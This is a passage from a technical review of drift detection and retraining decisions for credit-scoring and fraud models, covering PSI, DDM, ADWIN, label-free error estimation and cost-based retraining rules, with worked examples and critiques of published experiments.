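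For a bank with a million customers, by contrast, the limit that gives 5% false alarms is so low that trivial changes are statistically significant. The conventional limits don't flag any value below 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that the lender decide in advance how large a change it can tolerate in any bin, then test whether the change exceeds that tolerance. The lender can base the tolerance on its effect on predicted defaults. If no risk grade's share moves by more than δ, the portfolio's predicted default rate moves by at most δ times the sum of the grades' default probabilities. For five grades with default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which sum to 30%, a tolerance of five percentage points limits the change to 1.5 points. This bound holds only if each grade's default probability stays the same.

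Testing many features multiplies the false alarms. If each of K independent tests has a false alarm rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% for 14 features and 92% for 50. A company that tests 50 features every day for a month should expect about 75 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, α, by the number of tests, K, so each of the 50 features must reach significance at the 0.1% level, which makes real drift harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times α/K, and flags that feature and all those before it. With 50 features, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.001 and the second with 0.002. This keeps the expected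 share of false alarms among the flagged features at or below 5%. An analyst who corrects only for the number of features still accumulates false alarms by repeating the tests every day.

A drift test can correctly detect a shift even though the model has not got worse. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two features can shift in ways that offset each other and leave the average predicted default probability unchanged. The meaning of a feature can also change. In one of their examples, a scorecard treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everybody's record. PSI rises and the scorecard rates people as riskier, although their actual risk is the same. The bank needs to correct the feature, but PSI alone does not show this.

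### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Better thresholds reduce false alarms, but no threshold lets a test on inputs detect pure concept drift, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. To prove this, let f be the model in service, which gives a case with features X the score f(X), and assume for simplicity that cases are independent.

1. The model is fixed, so the score depends only on X. If P(X) stays the same, the joint distribution of X and f(X) stays the same too.
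2. A new sample of features and scores therefore has the same distribution as it would have had without the drift. So does any statistic T calculated from it, including PSI, D, MMD and the AUC of a domain classifier.
3. If the test raises an alarm when T exceeds a limit c, then P(T > c) is the same with the drift as without it.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however large the concept drift is, and collecting more cases does not increase that chance.

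Suppose a payment company processes 1,000 gift card purchases a day, of which about 1%, or 10, are fraudulent. A gang then learns to imitate ordinary buyers, and the fraud rate rises to 10%, or 100 purchases a day, while the number of purchases and the distribution of their recorded features stay the same. The company's model still gives these purchases a 1% probability of fraud, and tests that compare old and new inputs detect no change.

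A real gang would probably add purchases without driving away honest customers, so volume would not stay constant, but this makes little practical difference here. If 90 frauds arrive on top of the usual 1,000 gift card purchases, gift cards rise from 1.00% to 1.09% of all payments. The PSI for purchase type is then about 0.00008, less than a thousandth of the conventional limit of 0.10. A company would have a better chance of detecting the frauds if it monitored gift card volume separately, because they would increase it by 9%.

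*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* checks the blind spot on LendingClub loans by flipping 3% of the default labels in the first year after the reference year, rising to 25% in the later years, while leaving the features unchanged. Four monitors of features and scores gave the same readings as before. Since the proof guarantees this result, the check mainly confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitors. The readings without any flipped labels are more informative about practice. Measured against 2008, the PSI of the features was above 0.5 in every later year, and all four monitors were above their alarm levels from 2012 to 2018, so a lender could not have used the alarms to decide when to retrain during those years.

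The same work proposes watching for disagreement between several models when the features have not changed, as a possible sign of concept drift. This can work only if at least one of the models has learned from newer labels. The proof rules it out for fixed models, because their disagreement is also a function of X.

### Tests on labelled errors

Once labels arrive, a company can test the model's errors directly. The drift detection method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, processes labelled cases one by one and records whether the model got each one right. After i cases with an error rate of p, the standard error of that rate is

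s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and compares the current sum with them:

- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min. The system starts saving new cases.
- **Drift:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min. The system trains a new model on the cases saved since the warning and resets its statistics.

Suppose a model has made errors on 1% of its first 10,000 cases, so s_min is about 0.1 percentage points. The warning level is then about 1.2% and the drift level about 1.3%. If the error rate on new cases doubles to 2%, the test reaches the warning level after roughly 1,100 more cases and the drift level after 2,500. A long history slows the test because p is an average over all cases since the last reset. After a million cases at 1%, the test would need about 20,000 more cases to reach the drift level following the same doubling.

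ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by dropping old cases. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed it to keep a window of recent results, each recorded as 0 for a correct prediction or 1 for an error. When a new result comes in, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the result to the window, which now has n entries.
2. It considers splits of the window into an older part with n₀ entries and a newer part with n₁, and calculates the error rate of each part.
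3. If the two rates differ by at least ε for any split, it discards entries from the old end of the window and checks again.
4. It stops when no split shows a difference that large.

The cut condition is

|older error rate − newer error rate| ≥ ε, where ε = √( ln(4n / δ) / 2h ) and h = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The user chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false cut at each step. The algorithm divides δ by n to account for the many splits it checks. To save memory and time, it stores the window as a small number of summaries and tries only the splits between them.

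This condition is very cautious when errors are rare. With 5,000 entries in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 5.2 percentage points, so a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would go unnoticed. Implementations therefore often use another formula that takes into account the variance σ² of the entries:

ε = √( 2σ² · ln(2n / δ) / h ) + 2 · ln(2n / δ) / 3h

With the same window, this gives about 1.6 points. ADWIN would need about 12,000 cases on each side of the change to detect the rise from 1% to 2%.

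DDM can monitor any yes-or-no outcome and ADWIN any quantity between 0 and 1, so neither has to monitor the overall error rate, which is a poor choice for fraud. For example, a company with 100,000 payments and 200 frauds a day might have a model that misses 60 frauds and flags 380 genuine payments by mistake. If the model starts to miss 70 frauds, the error rate rises from 0.44% to 0.45%. The daily number of errors varies by about 21 by chance alone, so ten extra errors do not stand out. The company is more likely to notice the change if it tests only the frauds and counts each missed one as an error.

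### How long a fall in recall takes to detect

In that example, recall falls from 70% to 65%. The standard error of a 70% recall measured on n frauds is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For one day's 200 frauds, it is 3.2 percentage points, so the fall is about 1.5 standard errors. If the company raises an alarm whenever daily recall is two standard errors below normal, it will detect the fall on only about a third of days. For a week's 1,400 frauds, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the fall is about four standard errors and the same rule would detect it in nearly every week. A company with 20 frauds a day would need ten weeks to collect 1,400.

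The label delay comes on top. With the delays that Han and colleagues measured at Ant International, the evidence from one week of payments would build up as follows:

| Days after the week ends | Fraud labels received | Number of labelled frauds | Size of the fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 924 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 86% | 1,204 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 94% | 1,316 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 98% | 1,372 | 4.0 |

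The company could therefore detect the fall about 37 days after it began, and waiting another two months for nearly complete labels would add little evidence. But if cardholders report large, conspicuous frauds first, and the model is good at catching those, recall measured after 30 days will be higher than its final value. The company should compare it with the recall of earlier weeks, also measured after 30 days, because comparing it with their final recall could hide the fall.

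All this assumes that the company learns the outcome of high-scoring payments. If it blocks them, the only labelled frauds are the ones the model missed. A rise in chargebacks could then mean that the model has got worse or that fraudsters are making more attempts. To estimate recall, the company has to let some high-scoring payments through or investigate a sample of blocked ones.

Lenders wait longer for outcomes and often have fewer bad ones to count. For 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 defaults, so nine defaults would still be within two standard errors of the expected five. With 10,000 customers, a true default rate of 5.5% would produce about 550 defaults instead of 500, which is 2.3 standard errors above the expected number, but the lender would learn this only at the end of the year.

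### Estimating errors before the labels arrive

Researchers have tried to estimate a model's errors before the true labels arrive. The simplest method uses the model's own predicted probabilities, which can replace the missing labels if the model is calibrated.

Suppose a model gives 900 payments a 1% probability of fraud each and 100 payments a 40% probability each, and the company flags only the 100. The company expects 9 frauds in the first group and 40 in the second, so its estimated recall is 40 / 49, or 82%. If the mix of payments changes, the company can immediately recalculate the estimate from the new scores.

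The calculation assumes that the probabilities are still correct for the new data. That can be true under covariate shift, but concept drift is a change in those probabilities. If the fraud rate among the 900 rises to 10%, they contain 90 frauds and true recall is 40 / 130, or 31%, but the estimate remains 82%. The calculation would have been misleadingly reassuring for the LendingClub models that Shoeibi and colleagues tested, because in 2016 they ranked borrowers as well as before but predicted far too few defaults.

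Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. They argue that this can be easier than predicting the outcome itself, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the first handles badly. The method has four steps:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled cases.
2. On other labelled cases, choose what counts as a high error, and choose a cut-off above which the estimator flags a case. The researchers try a grid of combinations, discard those in which 20% or more of the flags are wrong, and keep the one that catches the largest share of high errors.
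3. Track the share of live cases that the estimator flags.
4. Subtract the share that it flagged wrongly in step 2, along with margins for sampling error. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the original share of high errors plus a tolerance.

For example, suppose that 11% of the labelled cases had high errors and the estimator flagged 10% of all labelled cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. It now flags 15% of live cases. If it still wrongly flags at most 2% of all cases, at least 13% of live cases have high errors, which is more than 11% and suggests that the model has got worse. A more sensitive version compares the result with the 8% that the estimator correctly flagged before. It would raise an alarm even if the estimator flagged only 12% of live cases, because at least 10% would then have high errors. Both calculations leave out the margins and the tolerance.

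The margins come from confidence sequences, which are limits that, with a chosen probability, hold at all times simultaneously. A company can therefore check after every payment and still keep the chance of a false alarm below a set limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas built such a test for errors measured on labelled data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), and Amoukou and colleagues later adapted it.

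Without labels, the false alarm guarantee holds only if the running average of the share of live cases that the estimator wrongly flags never exceeds the share it wrongly flagged in the labelled data. This condition fails if, say, a lender starts to attract many good borrowers whom the estimator mistakes for difficult cases.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the method on four tabular datasets, including one on home equity credit. They created shifts by removing groups of cases from the training data and bringing them back later. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The two detection rates are not strictly comparable because each version had its own definition of harm, based on what it would have detected with true labels. In another experiment,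 the researchers trained models to predict incomes in one American state in 2014 and tested them on data from other states and years. Both versions used the same definition of harm this time, and the main method detected 48% of harmful shifts while the simpler one detected 1%.

These results are useful for covariate shift, especially since the error estimators were weak. The method's assumption limits false alarms but does not prevent missed ones. Its alarm depends only on the features of live cases, so it has the same blind spot as PSI, and the same proof applies. In the gift card example, the estimator would flag the same share of purchases before and after the gang arrived.

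Prinster and colleagues (2025) proposed weighted conformal test martingales, which can detect concept drift because they use labels. For each labelled case, the method measures the prediction's error and calculates a p-value, which is the share of comparable earlier cases with an error at least as large. The p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but more of them are small if the model has got worse.

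The martingale works like a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 as long as there is no drift. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs. If 80% of p-values fall below 0.5 after a drift, capital of 1 typically grows to 20 in about 16 cases.

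The weights allow for mild covariate shift. If foreign cards rise from 10% to 20% of payments, each earlier foreign-card payment counts twice and each domestic one counts 0.89 times, so the change in mix does not set off the alarm by itself. To calculate the weights, the company must estimate how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and the old data must include every kind of case that now occurs. An alarm then suggests either concept drift or a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct, and a separate test on the inputs can help tell the two apart. A payment company would still have to wait for chargebacks to calculate the p-values, so even a test that needs only 16 labelled cases could take weeks to raise an alarm.

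## Experiments on false alarms and missed drift

Several recent experiments measured how often monitors of inputs and scores raise false alarms in routine use and how much drift they miss.

### Thirty days without drift

Singh ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on American census records with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so nothing had drifted and every alarm was false. PSI used ten bins per feature and an alarm threshold of 0.2.

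The chi-square approximation gives a prediction to compare with the results. The reference data contained about 30,000 records, so the 1/n term is negligible and the PSI for one feature is approximately a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom divided by the batch size. The last column assumes that the features are independent and that a PSI above 0.2 on any one feature triggers an alarm.

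| Records per batch | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Predicted for one feature | Predicted for 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 10.6 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The prediction fits batches of 50 but is far too low for the larger ones. Rare categories are a likelier cause of the gap than small batches alone, which raised a test's false alarm rate only from the intended 5% to 5.8% when Ba simulated samples of 100 with five categories. A category that makes up 1% of the reference data is missing from a batch of 100 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a batch of 200. Some software replaces the missing category's share with a tiny number, such as 0.01%, to keep PSI finite. Each missing category then adds (0.0001 − 0.01) · ln(0.0001 / 0.01) = 0.046, so five of them push PSI above 0.2. Singh does not report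 how the study treated empty bins, so this explanation is a guess.

At this rate, a lender with 150 applications a day that retrained after every alarm would fit about 12 unnecessary models a month. Payment companies have much larger batches, but some loan portfolios are smaller than any that Singh tried. Potgieter and colleagues cite South African banks that report portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. Real data would probably cause more alarms than random draws do, because customers behave differently at weekends and after payday.

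### Drift in one feature

Singh then raised the ages of the people in the batches by an amount that grew over ten days to a maximum of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The table shows the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm with batches of 200. Even a good detector would miss the shift on some of the first days, when it was still small. LSDD (least-squares density difference) estimates the difference between two distributions directly.

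| Detector | False alarm days, out of 30 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.2 | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Domain classifier | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

KS did best overall, but the experiment favoured it because Singh changed one numerical feature, which is the kind of drift KS tests for, and never changed the relationships between features. MMD probably failed because of its kernel width, σ. The census records include a survey weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling of the features. If σ is large enough to suit that weight, a 20-year difference in age barely affects the similarity that MMD computes between two records.

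Singh also did not measure any income model's errors on the older population, so we don't know whether the drift made such a model less accurate. Some of these "correct" alarms might have led a company to replace a model that still worked.

### What the Bonferroni correction costs

Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss more drift. The published numbers don't support either claim. For KS, LSDD and MMD, the false alarm counts are the same with and without the correction at every batch size, and Singh gives no detection rates for the corrected tests.

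The stricter threshold may have applied in both cases. A test with a 5% false alarm rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and one at Singh's corrected level of 0.7% should raise about 0.2. The three detectors averaged between 0.2 and 0.3. The corrected level is odd, since 5% divided by 14 features is 0.36%. Another possible explanation for the KS result is the software library Singh used, from the company Seldon. Its *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* manual page describes a detector that corrects for the number of features when it tests a whole batch, and its source code uses the Bonferroni correction by default.

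Ba makes a direct comparison using a simulation with 20 features, five of which had drifted. Each feature had five categories, and each sample had 1,000 records.

| Correction | Drifted features detected | False alarms among flagged features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 26.2% |
| Bonferroni | 61.2% | 0.1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 91.2% | 4.8% |

The drop in detection rate from the Bonferroni correction looks too large for the drift that Ba describes, which corresponds to a true PSI of about 0.10. In theory, the test statistic for such a feature averages about 54. The correction raises the alarm limit only from 9.5 to 16.4, so the test should still detect the drift more than 99% of the time. For a smaller drift, with a true PSI of 0.02, the correction should lower the detection rate from 71% to 32%.

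### Testing in batches

For a company with millions of records, the difficulty is more often computing time. The batched distance method of Tan and colleagues uses three sets of records: the training set, a reference set from the same population, and the new data. It works as follows:

1. Split each set into n batches of k records.
2. Match each training batch with one reference batch and one new batch.
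3. Measure the distance from the training batch to the reference batch, and from the training batch to the new batch. The distance can be MMD or another measure.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first to get a difference, d, for each of the n matches.
5. Apply a paired t-test, t = mean(d) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen level, such as 5%.

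The reference set shows how large the distances are without drift. The test is paired because both distances involve the same training batch. If that batch is unusual, both distances tend to rise, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the effect.

Suppose there are 100 matches, the new batches are on average 0.003 further from the training batches than the reference batches are, and s is 0.010. Then t = −0.003 / (0.010 / 10) = −3, which gives a p-value of about 0.3% and triggers an alarm.

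Batching makes MMD faster by a factor equal to the number of batches times the number of random splits. Without batching, comparing 10,000 old records with 10,000 new ones takes 100 million comparisons, and a permutation test with 100 random splits repeats them 100 times, for a total of ten billion. With 100 batches of 100 records, the batched method needs 100 × 100² comparisons, or one million.

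Tan and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 features, allowing each about 100 million operations. Within that limit, the permutation tests could process only 100 records, the batched tests 10,000 and KS 87,900. The table shows how often each test missed three kinds of drift in 100 runs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and PSI is the sum of KL in both directions.

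| Drift | Batched MMD | Batched KL | Permutation MMD | Permutation KL | KS with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean rises by 0.04 standard deviations | 1% | 91% | 84% | 93% | 0% |
| Every variance rises by 1% | 96% | 16% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Correlation between features rises from 0 to 0.05 | 63% | 5% | 92% | 97% | 91% |

No single test detected all three. KS detected even the smallest change in means tested, 0.01 standard deviations, but missed nearly every change in correlation because it examines one feature at a time. The batched tests usually beat the permutation tests. The one clear exception was in detecting a rise in correlation to 0.08 with the earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one sample into the other. The batched test missed 91% of these cases, while the permutation test missed 53% despite using only 76 records.

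These results compare the tests at a fixed amount of computing. They don't show that batching makes better use of the same records, and it probably doesn't, because it discards all comparisons between records in different batches. The large sample also gave KS an advantage, though KS could detect changes in the means without it. In a later experiment where all the tests had 5,000 new records, KS missed a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in 13% of runs, and batched MMD missed it in 52%.

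Since each test has its own weakness, Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine the results of four tests. The training data were past cases in which the company knew whether drift had occurred. The best combined detector was right 71.4% of the time, and the best single test 57.5%. But 12 of the 13 test scenarios contained drift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time. The combined detector also had a false alarm rate of 9%, compared with 4% for batched KL.

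All this evidence comes from normally distributed random numbers, although the researchers work at American Express. Card payment data include categorical values, extreme amounts and repeated purchases by the same person. Repeated purchases matter most for the t-test, which assumes independent batches. If a few busy merchants appear in every batch, the test may overstate the certainty of its results.

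### Four monitors on LendingClub loans

The LendingClub experiment that illustrated the blind spot, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, also tested how the same monitors react when the features change. The independent researcher Oleg Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and monitored it on each later year to 2018, using 1.37 million loans in total. Four monitors contributed to a composite score:

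| Monitor | What it measures | Alarm level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | Change in the model's scores | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Feature PSI | Change in the inputs | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Prediction entropy | How uncertain the predictions are | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Confidence KS | Change in the model's confidence | 0.15 | 1/4 |

Solozobov damaged the data in three ways, each more severe in later years. In the first, he added random noise to borrowers' income, debt ratio and use of revolving credit. In the second, he added the same noise and flipped between 2% and 20% of the default labels. In the third, he flipped labels without adding noise.

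The noise raised feature PSI by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92. Flipping labels didn't change the readings at all, with or without the noise, because the monitors don't use labels. This result therefore doesn't show how often pure concept drift happens. Estimating that would require mature labels from many real portfolios, to find periods when defaults changed but the features didn't. The LendingClub records contain no such period relative to 2008, because the features in every later year were very different from those in 2008.

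The noise scenario is called "covariate drift", but it also changes P(Y|X), as Solozobov acknowledges. If a borrower's recorded income becomes partly random while the outcome stays the same, income becomes a weaker predictor of default.

The composite score was much less informative than the separate readings. Each monitor adds nothing until it passes its alarm level, then adds its full weight. In 2009 and 2010, feature PSI and entropy were above their levels, which gave 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583. In 2011, confidence KS also passed its level and raised the composite to 0.833. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors were above their levels, so the composite stayed at its maximum of 1 and could not reflect any further damage. Noise changed the composite only in 2011, when score PSI was already at 0.243, just below its alarm level of 0.25.

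One of the four may have had little to do with drift. The entropy of a predicted default probability p is −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p is 11%. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every borrower an 11% probability would therefore be at the alarm level. LendingClub's default rate was 13% in 2009, so this monitor could have been above its alarm level from the start simply because the loans were risky.

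The raw readings don't saturate, but they are hard to interpret without an undamaged copy of the data. In 2013, noise raised feature PSI from 1.890 to 1.944. A lender would have seen only the 1.944 and could not have known how much of it came from the noise. Entropy and confidence KS fell, from 0.765 to 0.736 and from 0.406 to 0.380, which would suggest that the data had become slightly more normal.

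Much of this trouble comes from comparing every year with 2008. A lender that retrained its model would normally update the reference data too, which would lower the readings. But if each year is compared only with the one before, a slow drift can stay below the alarm level every year and still add up to a large change. Saturation is also less likely over short periods. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* covers 182 days of card payments, in which feature PSI stayed below 0.07 when no drift was added. The monitors detected every case of added noise but again missed concept drift that left the features unchanged.

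### What to do after an alarm

Under the old PSI convention, a value above 0.25 can be a reason to rebuild the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use such limits without considering how often they give a wrong answer. The experiments suggest a more basic objection, which is that even a correct alarm doesn't identify why the data changed, and only some causes call for a new model. That is why du Pisanie and colleagues tell businesses to investigate the reason for a shift.

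The data feed is a sensible place to start, because a fault there can invalidate every later check. An analyst can see which features and bins account for most of the PSI, then look for missing values, new codes, changed units or definitions altered by a supplier. If the feed is at fault, the remedy is to repair it and rescore the affected cases.

If the feed is sound, the analyst next examines the mix of cases. A new product, a marketing campaign or a holiday may have brought in more customers of a kind the model already handles well. The analyst can reweight older labelled cases to match the new mix and see whether the model's estimated performance falls. If it doesn't, the alarm gives no reason to retrain, though the company may still want to update the reference data so that the same shift doesn't set off an alarm every day. If the older data contains no similar customers, reweighting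 won't work and the company needs labels for the new ones.

The last check compares recent labels with earlier ones at the same stage of maturity to see whether the relation between features and outcomes has changed. If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. If it now ranks cases badly and a candidate model trained on newer data does better, there is a good argument for retraining.

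A payment company can start this last check before chargebacks arrive. In the earlier example, where fraud among gift card purchases rose from 1% to 10%, a random sample of 100 purchases would contain about ten frauds instead of one. Investigators who can call 100 cardholders a day could find most of these frauds within a day or two. Such samples would also be worth taking occasionally when no alarm has sounded, because the input monitors would have missed this change.

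## The theory of when an update is worth its cost

A candidate model can outperform the one in service and still not be worth releasing. Training, testing and approving it cost money, and the improvement may not last long enough to recover that expense. Researchers have proposed several rules for weighing the cost of an update against the cost of waiting, but they have tested them mostly on data from outside finance, with labels that arrive promptly.

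### A simple model of the update interval

An invented payment company illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each day of a model's age adds g euros to the company's daily losses, an update costs c, and the company updates every τ days. The extra losses between two updates add up to gτ²/2, so the mean daily cost is

c/τ + gτ/2

Updating more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

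τ = √(2c/g)

With c = €20,000 and g = €400, the best interval is 10 days. The company then spends €2,000 a day on updates and loses €2,000 a day to ageing, or €4,000 in total. The exact interval matters little, since updating every 5 days or every 20 days costs €5,000 a day, only 25% more. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of g, so a company that overestimates g by a factor of four updates every 5 days and its costs rise by the same 25%.

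This assumes that a new model is up to date on the day of its release. If labels take d days to arrive, the newest usable training data is d days old, so the new model is in effect d days old too. That adds gd to the daily cost, regardless of the interval between updates. A 30-day delay adds €12,000 a day and brings the daily total to €16,000.

If software makes the updates without anyone's approval, at €200 each, the best interval falls to one day, and the cost of updates and ageing falls from €4,000 to €400 a day. The label delay still costs €12,000 a day, so the total falls by only a little under a quarter, to €12,400. The company would save as much by getting its labels nine days sooner.

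*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that theories of retraining costs typically ignore the time it takes to train and deploy a model. That time has the same effect as label delay. If testing and approval take ten days, they add €4,000 a day to the cost of manual retraining, and switching to automatic updates would save €7,600 a day instead of €3,600. More than half of that saving would come from releasing each model sooner, and the rest from cheaper, more frequent updates.

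Real models don't degrade this steadily. Their losses may level off once they have lost the advantage they gained from recent data. If losses rise by €400 a day for five days and then stay at €2,000, an update saves at most €5,000. A €20,000 update would never pay for itself, although the formula still gives an update interval of ten days. With a 30-day label delay, even a free update would save nothing, because the new model's losses would already have levelled off when it was deployed. The three-year-old LendingClub models that Shoeibi and colleagues tested ranked borrowers almost as well as new ones, so for ranking alone g was close to zero.

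Losses can also fall again when an old pattern returns. For example, a model trained before the Christmas shopping season may suit January better than one trained in December. When a new fraud gang arrives, losses may jump within a day, so a company needs to time its next update well, and it cannot do that by updating at fixed intervals.

### Acting on evidence of a change

One way to time an update is to compare the costs of two mistakes, as Katz (2026) proposes in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Retraining when nothing has changed incurs a "churn cost", which includes computing, staff time and the risk of a faulty release. Waiting when the data has changed incurs a "bias cost", the losses until the company catches up. The company should retrain when

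P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If a change is certain, retraining pays when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If a change is uncertain but would leave the model stale for ten days, at a cost of $5,000, the company should retrain once the probability of a change exceeds 20%.

This probability depends on both the drift test's accuracy and how often harmful changes occur. Suppose harmful changes begin in 2% of weeks, and a weekly test detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a harmful change after an alarm is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, which is just enough to justify retraining. If the false alarm rate were 10%, the probability would be 14%, and the company should wait for more evidence. Katz suggests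 assuming a higher starting probability around events such as product launches and price changes.

Katz's *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) bases the decision to retrain on an estimate of the loss instead of the probability of a change. A shadow model keeps learning from new data while the deployed model stays fixed, and the company retrains when the shadow model's expected advantage over the next period exceeds the cost of retraining. Because the rule looks only one period ahead, it can reject worthwhile updates. A daily version would never make an update that costs €20,000 and saves €4,000 a day, even though the update would pay for itself in five days. The two models also move apart when nothing has changed, because the shadow model has seen more data. Katz therefore subtracts the gap that would be normal for a deployed model of that age.

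These rules help little when software updates the model with almost every batch of data. The company then has to decide how much each new case should change the model, mainly by choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

### Planning several updates ahead

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, plan over a longer horizon. Three of the five researchers worked at Block, the payments company that owns Cash App. They divide time into T periods, and in each one the company either keeps its model or retrains. The cost of a schedule is

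C = eN · (α · number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

where N is the number of predictions per period, e is the cost of one error and α = c/(eN). The ratio α therefore expresses the cost of retraining as an error rate. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary of the method, describes α as the dollar value of a percentage point of accuracy, but that is closer to eN. A high α means that retraining is expensive.

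Suppose retraining costs €20,000, an error costs €50 and the company scores 100,000 payments a day. Then eN is €5 million and α is 0.004, so the daily cuts in the error rate must add up to 0.4 percentage points before retraining pays for itself. In the earlier example of a model that came to miss 70 of 200 daily frauds instead of 60, restoring its recall would cut the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, so retraining would take 40 days to pay for itself.

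Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule, r*. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, in any period, between two models trained one period apart. Then

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

If the right-hand side is below 1, the company should not retrain at all. The proof bounds the saving from one more retraining after r earlier ones. The new model is at most T − r periods newer than the one it replaces, and its error rate is lower by at most L for each of those periods. The company can use the new model for at most T − r periods, so the saving is at most L(T − r)². Once this is less than α, another retraining costs more than it saves.

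For a lender planning 12 months ahead with α = 0.1 and L = 0.001, √(α/L) is 10, so the limit allows two retrainings, but even one would be too many. The best time for a single retraining is halfway through the year, which gives the lender a model six months newer for six months. That saves at most 6 × 6 × 0.001 = 0.036, which is less than α. The limit is loose because the longer the lender waits to retrain, the less time remains to use the new model. The proof also leaves out any benefit in the period of the retraining, so the limit is strictly correct only if the new model enters service one period later.

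To choose when to retrain, the researchers built the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), which works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate of each past model on the data from its own period and later ones. The experiments started with 21 such measurements.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the model's training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how far the average features have moved.
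3. Use the predictions and their uncertainty to estimate the range of total costs if the company retrains now and if it waits.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.

They tested UPF on five real datasets and two simulated ones, over eight periods each. The strongest alternative was usually CARA, from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), but on iWild it was ADWIN. The table gives the area under the curve of total cost against α, so lower is better. The last column is for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of future error rates.

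| Dataset | What the model predicts | UPF | Best alternative | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Whether the price will rise | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.422 |
| Airplanes | Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 |
| YelpCHI | Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 |
| Epicgames | Which game reviews become top critiques | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3170 |
| iWild | Animals in photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
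| Gauss | Simulated covariate shift | 0.3829 | 0.3841 | 0.3724 |
| Circles | Simulated concept drift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 | 0.0627 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, but its lead was under half a percent on three of those six, including YelpCHI, the dataset most like fraud detection. Its lead on iWild was 18%, though that figure comes from only three trials.

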